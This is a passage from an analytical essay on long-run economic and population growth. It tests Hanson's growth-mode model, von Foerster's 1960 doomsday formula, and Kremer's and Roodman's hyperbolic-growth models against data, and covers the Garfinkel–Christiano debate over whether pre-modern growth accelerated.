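Three of these dates had passed before Hanson revised the paper, and 1996 is now thirty years ago. In the 2008 article, he counts nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, and says that we seem already overdue for another switch. The missed dates could equally well mean that the rule is wrong. If a missed date only makes a switch overdue, the rule is very hard to refute.

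The article's only future date, around 2075, comes from the 16 doublings of brain size. It requires six more doublings after 2008. These would take until 2098 at 15 years each, or until the 2120s at the current pace of about 20 years each. The date therefore also depends on growth speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time. The same is true of 2067 and 2075 in the second row of the table, which are calculated by assuming that industry's own output doubles every 6.3 years from 2020 onwards.

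### The record since 2000

Hanson's model can now be compared with the quarter-century of growth since he proposed it. In the CES version, industry's share reaches one half in 2020. Growth should then be the average of industry's 11% and farming's 0.08%, or about 5.5% a year. (These are continuous rates; 5.5% is equivalent to 5.7% compounded annually.) The world economy should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years, and its growth should have been accelerating.

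The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives average growth of 3.7% a year for 2000–19 and about 3.4% for 2024–25. ABC News reported a later figure of 3.5% for 2025. The forecast for 2026 is weaker, partly because of war in the Middle East, but the IMF expected only 3.4% even on its pre-war assumptions.

For a fair comparison, we should add De Long's allowance for new goods to the IMF figures, since Hanson fitted his models to data that included it.

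| Growth of world product per year | CES model | Sum | IMF | IMF plus 0.7 for new goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–19 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 5.8% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |

The CES model's growth estimate is clearly too high even after the adjustment. It implies that world product nearly tripled over the twenty years to 2019, while the IMF's average growth rate implies that it doubled. The sum model is much closer, as it was in the test on data up to 1900, so the CES model, which Hanson prefers, has done worse in both tests.

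Hanson's model covers two million years, and he acknowledges that its curves miss fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so a slow quarter-century does not refute the general idea of growth modes. It does count against the claim that the world is halfway to a 6.3-year doubling time, and his forecasts of a one- or two-week doubling time in the next mode depend on that claim. If industrial growth has already reached its full speed, with a doubling time of 15 to 20 years, the same speed-ups of 60 to 250 times would give the next mode a doubling time of three weeks to four months, which is still faster than any in history.

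### A test against prehistory

In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson noted that many people believe in a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. His model has no such event. He said it predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago to nearly the full growth rate of the farming era about 5,000 years ago, much as it accelerated between 1600 and 1900.

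He then quoted a report in the journal Science on new archaeological finds. Hunters in South Africa had made stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. A 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many artefacts typical of much later sites, which suggested that farming villages had early roots. According to the report, many archaeologists now attribute apparent revolutions to gaps in the record or to changing conditions.

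The finds are evidence against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, and to that extent they support Hanson. But they show what people could make, which is at best indirect evidence of how fast population or output grew. We would also expect a slow build-up if there had been no separate growth modes.

The prediction also does not match the fitted model. With *a* at 2.4, farming's effect on growth 100,000 years ago is far too small to notice, and the growth rate does not reach twice the hunting rate until about 7900 BC. Hanson seems to have assumed instead that the switch to farming was as gradual as the switch to industry, after adjusting for the slower pace of the hunting era. This is reasonable, but it contradicts the paper's conclusion that the farming switch was the sharper of the two. The finds in Jordan, if they are typical, count against the fitted value of *a*.

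A reader of the post objected that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction. If growth jumped in 2130, Hanson would be right, but most people who had heard the forecast would not have lived to see it. Comparing the model with recent growth partly meets this objection, because it is a test that doesn't require waiting for the next switch.

### Two or three switches

The model's greatest weakness as a forecasting tool is that it rests on so few cases. World product data show two switches between growth modes, to farming and to industry, and brain growth adds a third if we accept it. Two or three cases are too few to tell how much such switches normally vary.

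Even the number of switches depends on the model. The ordinary sum has four economic modes, and the three switches between them speed up growth by about 270, 15 and 4 times. Hanson projects forwards a pattern in which each mode is over a hundred times as fast as the last, but that pattern appears only in the CES version. He has a good reason to distrust the extra mode, which has a 58-year doubling time, because it seems to be there only to make the switch to industry gradual enough. But the two versions fit almost equally well, so the data hardly favour the CES version.

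One way to be honest about a small sample is to calculate probabilities instead of dates, as a forecaster did in 2022. He assumed that a mode is equally likely to end in any doubling, however long it has already lasted, and that we do not know how likely that is. The only evidence he used was the number of doublings in each mode, about 8.9 for hunting, 7.5 for farming and at least 10 for industry, which add up to 26.4. With a standard neutral starting assumption, the probability that industry lasts for at least n more doublings is

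(26.4 / (26.4 + n))².

This gives a 14% chance that the industrial mode ends within two more doublings, or about 40 years at the current pace. The chance rises to 29% for five doublings, roughly a century, and reaches one half at about eleven. Hanson, by contrast, found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within the next century, if one takes the model seriously and expects new switches to resemble old ones. The forecast here uses the same two completed modes but is much weaker because it allows for how little we can infer from them.

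The result is still sensitive to the assumptions. If very long modes are more common than the exponential distribution allows, the chance of a switch within two doublings falls to about 5%. The forecaster preferred the exponential version because the alternative gives significant weight to modes lasting thousands of doublings, which is probably beyond any physical limit. He also calculated that raising 14% to an even chance would require other evidence about six times as likely to appear if a switch were coming within two doublings as if it were not. In 2022 he thought progress in AI was far weaker evidence than that, although there has been much more progress since.

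A critic replied that the approach infers a law from two events. Calling the periods "phases" suggests a common mechanism, the critic argued, but farming, industry and whatever comes next might be three largely unrelated changes. Such a law should also predict the fourth switch and the seventh, but Hanson says his curve is no guide beyond the next one. The critic added that Kurzweil, whose extrapolations many people dismiss as naive, at least has dozens of data points for each trend.

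The forecaster answered that every forecast needs a model. Assuming that growth will continue at 3% is also a model, and the long record refutes it as a general rule. Kurzweil's trends have many data points, but they describe particular technologies that are only loosely connected to the whole economy, whereas farming and industry are changes in the economy itself. He admitted that his calculation did not justify the word "phase". He based the term on more detailed history, such as the long absence of rapid growth in China and India, which he thought made more sense if a new way of organising the economy had started in one place and spread.

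The reply gives good reason to assign some probability to a further switch, since growth has changed greatly before and might do so again. It does not justify the precise parts of Hanson's forecast, the doubling time in weeks and the date in the 2070s, because they would need a common mechanism that the critic says nobody has shown.

### Brains, the universe and the missing events

Hanson's longest list has five eras, with something different doubling in each: first the universe, then animal brains, then the hunting, farming and industrial economies. An obvious objection is that these are different kinds of thing, since the largest brain size belongs to a single species, while world product is a total for the whole economy.

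Hanson admits that brain growth is not obviously growth in world product. He includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until a land animal had hands and a human-sized brain, so brains were what mattered at the time. The forecast of extremely fast growth does not depend on the earliest eras, since the CES fit gives similar speed-ups at the transitions to farming and to industry.

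The article's date of 2075 is less secure because it depends on how we measure the animals. The body mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Hanson combines them into a doubling time of 34 million years for the largest brain, which gives 16 doublings since animals became common 550 million years ago. Body mass alone would give eight, and the next switch should then have happened long ago. Relative brain size would give eleven and put the switch in the 2020s. Hanson has a case for using absolute brain size, but the economic data give no reason to prefer it.

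The list also leaves out events that seem at least as important as farming, including writing, sexual reproduction and the origin of multicellular life. Hanson's answer for writing is that most innovations, including fire, writing and computers, happen within a growth era and do not change its basic growth rate. De Long's estimates are consistent with this, though estimates for so long ago are uncertain. World product roughly doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, when writing was new, and roughly doubled again in each of the next two thousand-year periods. If a singularity is a jump in the growth rate, writing was not one.

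That answer does not work for sex and multicellular life. Both appeared before the era of brain growth, in the period Hanson measures by the size of the universe. Changes to life on one planet could not have affected that size, so their absence from the list follows from the choice of measure and is not evidence that they mattered less. The same is true of the origin of life.

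## No separate singularities: history as one accelerating curve

Hanson reads the growth record as a few steady modes with jumps between them. Others read it as one process that has sped up from the start, because a larger population or economy grows faster than a smaller one. On this view, farming and industry are ordinary stretches of a single curve, and the only singularity is a finite-time blow-up, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. The most famous predicted date was Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

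In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) complained that growth theories with sharp breaks treat most of history as stagnation, even though that history produced the wheel, the plough, the compass and Euclidean geometry. The complaint applies less to Hanson's theory than to most, since his farming economy does grow.

### How a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date

Let N be the size of the population, or of world product, at time t. Under exponential growth, N grows at a fixed rate a. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises with size and equals aN^k, where k is some positive number. Then

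dN/dt = aN^(1+k).

The easiest way to solve this is to follow N^(−k), which shrinks as N grows. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate −kN^(−k−1) · dN/dt. This equals −ka, a constant, so N^(−k) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date T. Since N^(−k) = ka(T − t),

N = [ka(T − t)]^(−1/k),

which goes to infinity at T. This is hyperbolic growth.

The doubling times show why the date is finite. The time left before T is proportional to N^(−k), so whenever N doubles, the time left shrinks to 2^(−k) of what it was. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−k) times as long as the last. If the first takes D years, all of them together take

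D(1 + 2^(−k) + 2^(−2k) + …) = D / (1 − 2^(−k)) years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span of time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. When k is zero, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so the total is infinite and growth is exponential.

With k = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A population of one billion that needs 100 years to double reaches two billion in year 100, four billion in year 150 and eight billion in year 175, and becomes infinite in year 200. After twenty doublings, about 100 minutes remain, with infinitely many doublings still to come. With a smaller positive k, the population still becomes infinite, but later; for k = 1/2, it takes 341 years.

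If the current growth rate is g, the time left before the blow-up is 1/(kg). With k = 1, that is 50 years for a population growing at 2% a year and 100 years for one growing at 1%. The forecast requires the growth rate to keep rising, because at a constant 2% the blow-up would always be 50 years away.

### The formula of 1960

The date in November 2026 comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in Science by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually expect growth to slow as a population gets crowded, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. But Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that creatures able to communicate might form coalitions instead of competing, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population would then make a stronger coalition and grow faster.

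To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to copy another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990,

with a typical error of about 7%. The exponent of 0.990 corresponds to a k of 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper itself gives a margin of five and a half years either way.

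The table compares the formula with later estimates, which are Kremer's up to 1990 and the World Bank's for 2023.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
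| Mid-2023 | 54 billion | 8.06 billion |
| Start of 2025 | 96 billion | A little over 8 billion |

For thirty years after publication, the formula's estimates were close and, if anything, slightly low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. By 2025, it was too high by a factor of about twelve. Even if we move the blow-up to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, and leave the other numbers alone, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025.

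The formula also fails in the distant past. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated for fun that it gives a population of one, a single "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then thought the universe was only 24 billion years old. Even within the last two thousand years, the good fit depends on the population estimates used, since Kremer's figure for the year 1 is nearly twice the formula's.

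A better argument for the single curve is that the predicted date moved fairly little as the evidence grew. The 1960 paper calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports something similar for world product, using De Long's figures without his allowance for new goods. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implied a blow-up between 1700 and 2000. Growth between 500 and 1000 implied one around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implied one in the later twentieth century. These errors are large by ordinary standards, but an exponential curve fitted to the same data would have no blow-up date.

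Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect the formula to hold. They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", then proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would keep the average family just above two children. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published that year, reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and had heavy taxes on larger families in mind. Luis Rocha, who later discussed the paper with him, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the larger lesson was that past data are a poor guide to the future of systems that regulate themselves. Cohen's criticism that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing fewer children is therefore true of the formula but somewhat unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for smaller families.

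### More people, more ideas

The coalition argument is vague about how numbers produce growth, but Kremer supplied a mechanism. Suppose p people with technology A produce A·p^α on a fixed amount of land, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less. Income per head is then A·p^(α−1). His first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the eighteenth-century economist who argued that population grows until it presses on the food supply. If people have more surviving children whenever income rises above subsistence, better technology raises population rather than income per head. For income per head to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, each 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

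The second assumption concerns ideas. A plough is of use to one farmer at a time, but the idea of a plough costs the same to invent whether a thousand people use it or a million. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate g·p, proportional to the number of people. Putting the two assumptions together gives

growth rate of population = g·p / (1 − α),

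which is the hyperbolic equation with k = 1. More people have more ideas, the ideas feed more people, and those people have more ideas again.

Kremer compared population growth with population size over 37 periods, starting a million years ago. Annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line ran through zero, as the theory requires. By the rule above, that slope would put the blow-up about 63 years after 1960, in 2023. This is close to the earlier date, though Kremer used a different set of estimates.

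This is less independent support than it seems. Both growth and population were tiny for most of the record, so nearly any line through zero will pass close to the early points, and the recent ones determine the slope. When Kremer dropped the figures after 1960, he could also find a break in 1800, which he thought might reflect people becoming better at research. He saw this as a variation on his model, but Hanson could fairly call it a growth-mode switch. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the long record a reasonable though ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions whether growth rose with size as the theory requires.

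### Five isolated populations

The mechanism also predicts differences between places. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest in human history. If all five regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have been more technologically advanced by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

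| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Density predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that this order would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring if technology were unrelated to initial population.

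The quantities match less well. The model predicts a population density for the Americas that is less than a sixth of the actual figure. It also reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as it does in the world data. The ranking has other possible explanations too, since a large continent has not only more people but also more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more climates to learn from. Archaeologists who later checked models of this type against the evidence doubted that population size explains how complex a people's tools are. The test is still useful because it does not rely on the shape of the world growth curve, but with five regions it can support the mechanism only weakly.

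### Adding chance to the curve

A smooth curve can't represent events like the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an analysis for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), adds random shocks to its model. Growth in the model tends to rise with world product but also depends on luck, and the effects of good or bad luck persist. For example, if an early society happens to invent the wheel a thousand years sooner, everything that builds on the wheel comes sooner too.

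Roodman fitted the model to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the explosion came by 3000 BC, while in others it had not come by AD 5000. Despite this randomness, an eventual explosion was practically certain in the fitted model. The median date was 1527 when the simulations started from 10,000 BC, and 2047 when they started from the actual world product of 2019, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This range accounts for randomness and fitting error, but not for the chance that the equation itself is wrong.

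To test his model, Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and checked where the next real figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier data suggested, which favours Hanson, who expects a break in the growth pattern at industrialisation. Recent growth has been slower than the model predicted, which is a problem for any forecast of continued acceleration, including Hanson's.

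The slowdown is easy to miss because the level of world product in 2019 was close to the trend. Roodman's trend line reaches $500 trillion ten years before the end and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, which implies a k of about 0.56. For a blow-up in 2047, world product should already have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. With the same k, that rate puts the blow-up 49 years away instead of 28, and if growth stays at that rate, the blow-up will stay 49 years away.

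The model has some basis in economics. Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Four times as much is now available to invest, so each input gains four units and reaches 6, and output rises to 36. A generation later, by the same arithmetic, output reaches 1,764. If technology stayed at one unit, output would only double each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

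Standard growth theory avoids the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy invests in it. That is convenient but implausible, since richer societies spend more on research. But the example assumes that twice the research effort always yields twice the technology. Roodman found that explosions can still happen when ideas get harder to find, but whether they do depends on how much harder.

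### When the acceleration began

If k = 1, 1/N should fall in a straight line towards zero. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted 1/N against time, using population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. Physicists often plot the inverse of quantities that go to infinity, but Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, knew of no demographer who had done so.

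From 10,000 to 3000 BC, the data follow an exponential curve that doubles about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerates slowly until about 1700. For this whole period up to 1700, Yakovenko uses the equation

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C,

which behaves exponentially while N is small and hyperbolically once it is large. On this path the blow-up would come in 3130, and today's population would be only about 0.8 billion. Around 1693 the data move to a second curve of the same form, on which population grows about four times as fast. From roughly 1800 to 2000, 1/N is very nearly a straight line, and it points to zero in 2030.

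This result is awkward for the idea of one curve, because the hyperbola describes about three centuries rather than two thousand years, and a change of pace separates it from everything earlier. Yakovenko attributes that change to industry and fossil fuels, partly because carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000. But more people burn more fuel whatever drives population growth, so the correlation doesn't show which caused which. Whatever the cause, a curve with a bend at the start of industrialisation is fairly close to what Hanson describes. The remaining difference is that Hanson's industrial economy settles at a steady growth rate, while growth on this curve keeps accelerating until something stops it.

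After 2000, the points leave the straight line and 1/N levels off above zero. Yakovenko fits the turn with a formula in which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak only in the mid-2080s. The early peak is doubtful because world population was already 8.06 billion in mid-2023, and at about 1% growth a year it would pass 8.23 billion within about two years. The formula predicts a steep fall because it makes the decline mirror the rise, not because of any evidence about future births. His analysis is much better evidence that hyperbolic growth has ended than of what comes next.

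### Why the curve bent

People date the end of hyperbolic growth to 1960, 1968, 1993 or 2000, partly because some look at the growth rate and others at the number of people. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The 1960 formula gave a rate of only about 1.7% for 1968, so the real population was ahead of the formula's. The formula's rate rose to 2.1% by 1980 and 2.7% by 1990 while the real rate fell, but its population total didn't overtake the real one until the 1990s.

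Even with unlimited food, population growth would eventually have fallen below the curve. The formula required growth of 4% a year by about 2002, which few countries have ever sustained through births alone, and more than 50% by the start of 2025. Humans cannot reproduce that fast, because pregnancy takes nine months and children take years to grow up.

Population growth slowed well before it reached any biological limit, because people chose to have fewer children. In Kremer's full model, population cannot respond instantly to better technology, so as technology improves faster, births fall behind and income per head starts to rise. Extra income means more surviving children when people are poor, but at high incomes it tends to mean fewer, because education costs more and parents give up more earnings to raise a child. The acceleration therefore ends in prosperity instead of famine. Kremer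 published the model in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible, so it is more an explanation than a prediction.

In 2019, a blogger also used the same idea to explain why the world economy stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Once families became smaller, extra output went into higher incomes and more machines. Machines partly replaced the missing workers, but they could not invent anything. By this account, people's ideas still raised output, but the economy's doubling time stopped falling around 1960 because population no longer grew in step with output.

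The main evidence for this is that world product has grown enormously since 1960, but its growth rate hasn't risen. If the size of the economy were enough to speed up growth, growth should have accelerated further. AI Impacts leaves open whether the historical pattern depended on the size of the economy or of the population, and the recent record fits population better. The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas probably contributed too. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, a constant number of researchers makes slower and slower progress, and keeping growth steady requires more researchers every year. A rising share of the world's people has gone into research, which may be why growth held up as well as it did.

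The blogger also claimed that the Industrial Revolution did not break the trend in total output, and that growth only shifted from increasing the population to raising incomes. This claim fits the single curve but goes too far, since both Roodman's tests and Yakovenko's fits show unusually fast growth in the industrial period.

If the missing link is the conversion of output into minds, machines that can do research could restore it. A society could then spend its extra output on more artificial researchers, who would raise output further and so fund still more researchers. They would not need to be much cleverer than people, because Kremer's mechanism depends on the number of inventors, and they could multiply much faster than human families. This would not guarantee a return to hyperbolic growth, since the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the number of researchers,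 or energy or materials might run short. How fast an economy with machine labour could grow is a separate question. But the slowdown since the 1960s is weak evidence against a future acceleration, because it happened when only people could invent.

### What a blow-up date means

No population or economy can become infinite, so the equation must fail by its blow-up date. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This is plausible, since a trend that cannot continue must give way to something else, but the equation can't be used to predict what. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed. With delays in adopting new technology, it became very large but stayed finite.

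The population forecast is the one case whose outcome we know. An important change of regime did occur, but it consisted of smaller families and higher incomes, and it began more than half a century before the blow-up date. The population in the equation remained entirely human. Read literally, the formula predicted an unlimited number of humans, which is the opposite of their disappearance.

A blow-up date for world product is no more informative about Vinge's event. Hyperbolic growth in output could come from machines that people own and direct, or from machines that have taken over from them. The equation would look the same in both cases, because it tracks only the quantity N, not who controls it or who is still alive.

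## No singularity: whether human growth contains a break at all

Hanson's growth modes and the single accelerating curve both rest on the assumptions that the growth figures measure something important and are roughly right. A sceptic can reject one assumption and keep the other. The blog reader who compared human growth to a rise in the number of dinosaurs accepted the figures but doubted their importance. Others think growth matters a great deal, but doubt that anyone knows how fast it was before modern times.

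### One animal among others

By weight, humans are a very successful mammal. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and wild mammals about 60 million. Our World in Data estimates that humans now make up 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%.

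Comparisons with the world before humans are much less certain. By one widely cited estimate, humans have raised the total mass of large land mammals, including themselves, to about 4.5 times its level before the great extinctions of large animals. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* objects that the pre-extinction figure is very uncertain, and that the media and campaigners have largely ignored this. If wild herds were once much larger than estimated, people and cattle have mostly replaced other large animals, as successful newcomers often do.

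Other species have spread faster than humans and changed the planet more. After a settler released about two dozen rabbits in south-eastern Australia in 1859, rabbits colonised most of the land that suited them in about fifty years. Humans took tens of thousands of years to get from Africa to the southern tip of South America. World population has never grown by much more than 2% a year, a rate that elephants with enough food can easily exceed. Cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago. Plants today hold roughly four-fifths of the carbon in living things, and humans hold about one part in ten thousand. Even farming is older than humans, since some ants have grown fungus for food for tens of millions of years.

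A precedent is harder to find for a single species doing all this without dividing into many. Dinosaurs were a large group that spread by evolving into new species with different bodies. Humans kept nearly the same body and settled deserts, forests and the Arctic by changing their tools and clothes.

Human energy use is also unusual, because other animals live almost entirely on the energy in their food. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) reproduces E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales. In 1560, people used about four times as much energy as their food supplied, mostly from firewood and working animals. By 1850 they used 27 times as much as their food supplied, and coal provided 92% of the total. Earlier living things tapped new sources of energy, most importantly sunlight, only by evolving into new kinds of organism, whereas the English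 switched to coal in ten or twelve generations.

People also travel more. Nature Asia reports that human movement, measured as body mass multiplied by distance, has grown about 40-fold since the mid-nineteenth century. Total human body mass grew only about eightfold, so each tonne of people now moves about five times as far. The daily journey of plankton and small fish towards the surface and back is still comparable to all human walking and cycling.

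Output has grown in the same way. In Roodman's figures, world product rose about 100-fold between 1820 and 2019 while population rose between seven- and eightfold, so output per person rose about 13-fold. The comparison with dinosaurs works for the number of people but not for output per person, because no animal population has increased what each member produces by this much while its members' bodies stayed much the same.

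A sceptic can answer that unprecedented events are common in the history of life. Photosynthesis was once unprecedented too, and growth figures don't show that wealth matters more than oxygen. This is a fair answer, but it concedes that human growth is extraordinary and claims only that extraordinary growth need not matter. We can't settle that claim with growth figures.

### Where the ancient figures come from

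The comparison with animal numbers is closest before 1800, when the world product series is almost entirely a count of people. In an article for Open Philanthropy, Roodman calculates the first entry in his series, for 10,000 BC, by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for a year's bare subsistence. The result is $1.6 billion in 1990 prices.

If income per person stays at subsistence, output grows at exactly the same rate as population. The output series then adds no information about growth beyond what is in the population series. It also can't show whether living standards rose or fell, because the method assumes they stayed constant.

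The population figures are partly guesses as well. Rome and ancient China held censuses, but most societies did not. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose historical estimates many researchers use, defended their early figures by writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before his paper, as Garfinkel found in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

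Small errors in the population estimates matter a great deal here. The table keeps population fixed at 4 million in 10,000 BC and at Kremer's figure of 425 million in 1500, and changes his figure of 170 million for the year 1.

| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to 1 | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 231 million | 1,710 years | 1,710 years |
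| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

If Kremer's figure for world population in the year 1 is right, growth sped up after that date. If the true population was 36% larger, growth was equally fast before and after, and if it was 50% larger, growth slowed down. Nobody knows the population at that time accurately enough to rule out errors of this size.

Fitting curves to population estimates also risks circular reasoning. A scholar who believes that population rose steadily between two dates with better evidence will fill the gap with steadily rising numbers. An economist who later fits a curve to those numbers will reproduce the scholar's assumption and may mistake it for a law of history.

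### Garfinkel's case and two replies

In 2020 Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. Growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains the figures at least as well as a long acceleration. The best-supported datasets, some of them archaeological, fitted the long acceleration slightly worse.

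Garfinkel also fitted the hyperbolic equation, in which the growth rate is aN^k, to population data up to 1700. The fitted k could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but not Kremer's value of 1. Garfinkel gave this result little weight because the data were too poor to confirm or refute the theory.

He also had doubts about Kremer's mechanism. If economists estimate one of its main parameters from more recent data, the model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth. It probably also exaggerates the role of new ideas in early growth, since farmers could raise output just by clearing land, adopting crops from elsewhere or keeping more draught animals.

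Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value. Any k above zero leads to a blow-up, and Roodman's own estimate for world product was about 0.55, so ruling out a k of 1 is evidence against Kremer's version but not against acceleration in general. Garfinkel accepted this. However, Roodman's estimate uses data from the industrial era, so it partly measures the recent rise that nobody disputes. It is weaker evidence about whether growth was already accelerating before 1700.

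Roodman also complained that Garfinkel, like Hanson before him, never said what kind of errors his models allowed. Any curve fits any data if the errors can be as large and as regular as we like, so saying that one model fits better means little until the errors are specified. This is a good criticism of nearly everyone in the debate. But Roodman thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes rather than along a smooth curve, and his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay was its evidence from radiocarbon dating.

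That evidence comes from archaeologists who count the dated remains from each period and treat the count as a rough measure of population. In several regions the counts climb quickly around the time intensive farming began, which suggests separate jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distrusted the method because people who change their way of life also change how much they leave behind. He added that the supposed jumps came at different times and after different events. When he simulated smooth growth with random shocks, the results looked much like the archaeological data.

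Christiano agreed with Garfinkel that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were weak, and thought the population figure for the year 1 could well be wrong by a factor of two. But in his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he argued that discarding these figures removes one piece of evidence for acceleration without favouring a single transition, so people are left with whatever they found plausible beforehand. He found acceleration more plausible, because a model with three separate exponentials needs many more adjustable numbers. He also suspected that people take separate eras seriously only because of a folk belief in agricultural and industrial revolutions, which rests on the same kind of guesswork Garfinkel had rejected.

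Garfinkel conceded part of this, but growth figures were not his only reason for believing in separate eras. Foragers could not accumulate much property, farmers got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, and industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. He found it hard to believe that one equation with a few fixed numbers could describe all three. Christiano accepted a version of this argument for the shift to farming. If total food is the food people find plus the food they make, growth can change quite suddenly once they make more than they find. He saw no equally simple reason for a jump at industrialisation.

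Garfinkel was right about the evidence, and Christiano was right that missing evidence does not support a rival theory. Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on the period after 1500, when Christiano thought the acceleration was clear. Even then, the world figures are guesses for most countries until quite late. Maize and potatoes, which ships brought from the Americas to the Old World in those centuries, also probably caused much of the rise in population, and a one-time gain like that could easily be mistaken for part of a longer trend.

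### English growth before and after 1781

National records avoid some of these problems, and England's are among the longest. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) fitted a series of straight-line trends to yearly estimates of output from 1270 to 1913. The estimates cover England at first and Britain or the United Kingdom later.

| Period | Growth of total output per year | Doubling time |
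|---|---|---|
| 1270–1348 | About zero | – |
| 1353–1476 | −0.15% | – |
| 1477–1781 | 0.60% | 116 years |
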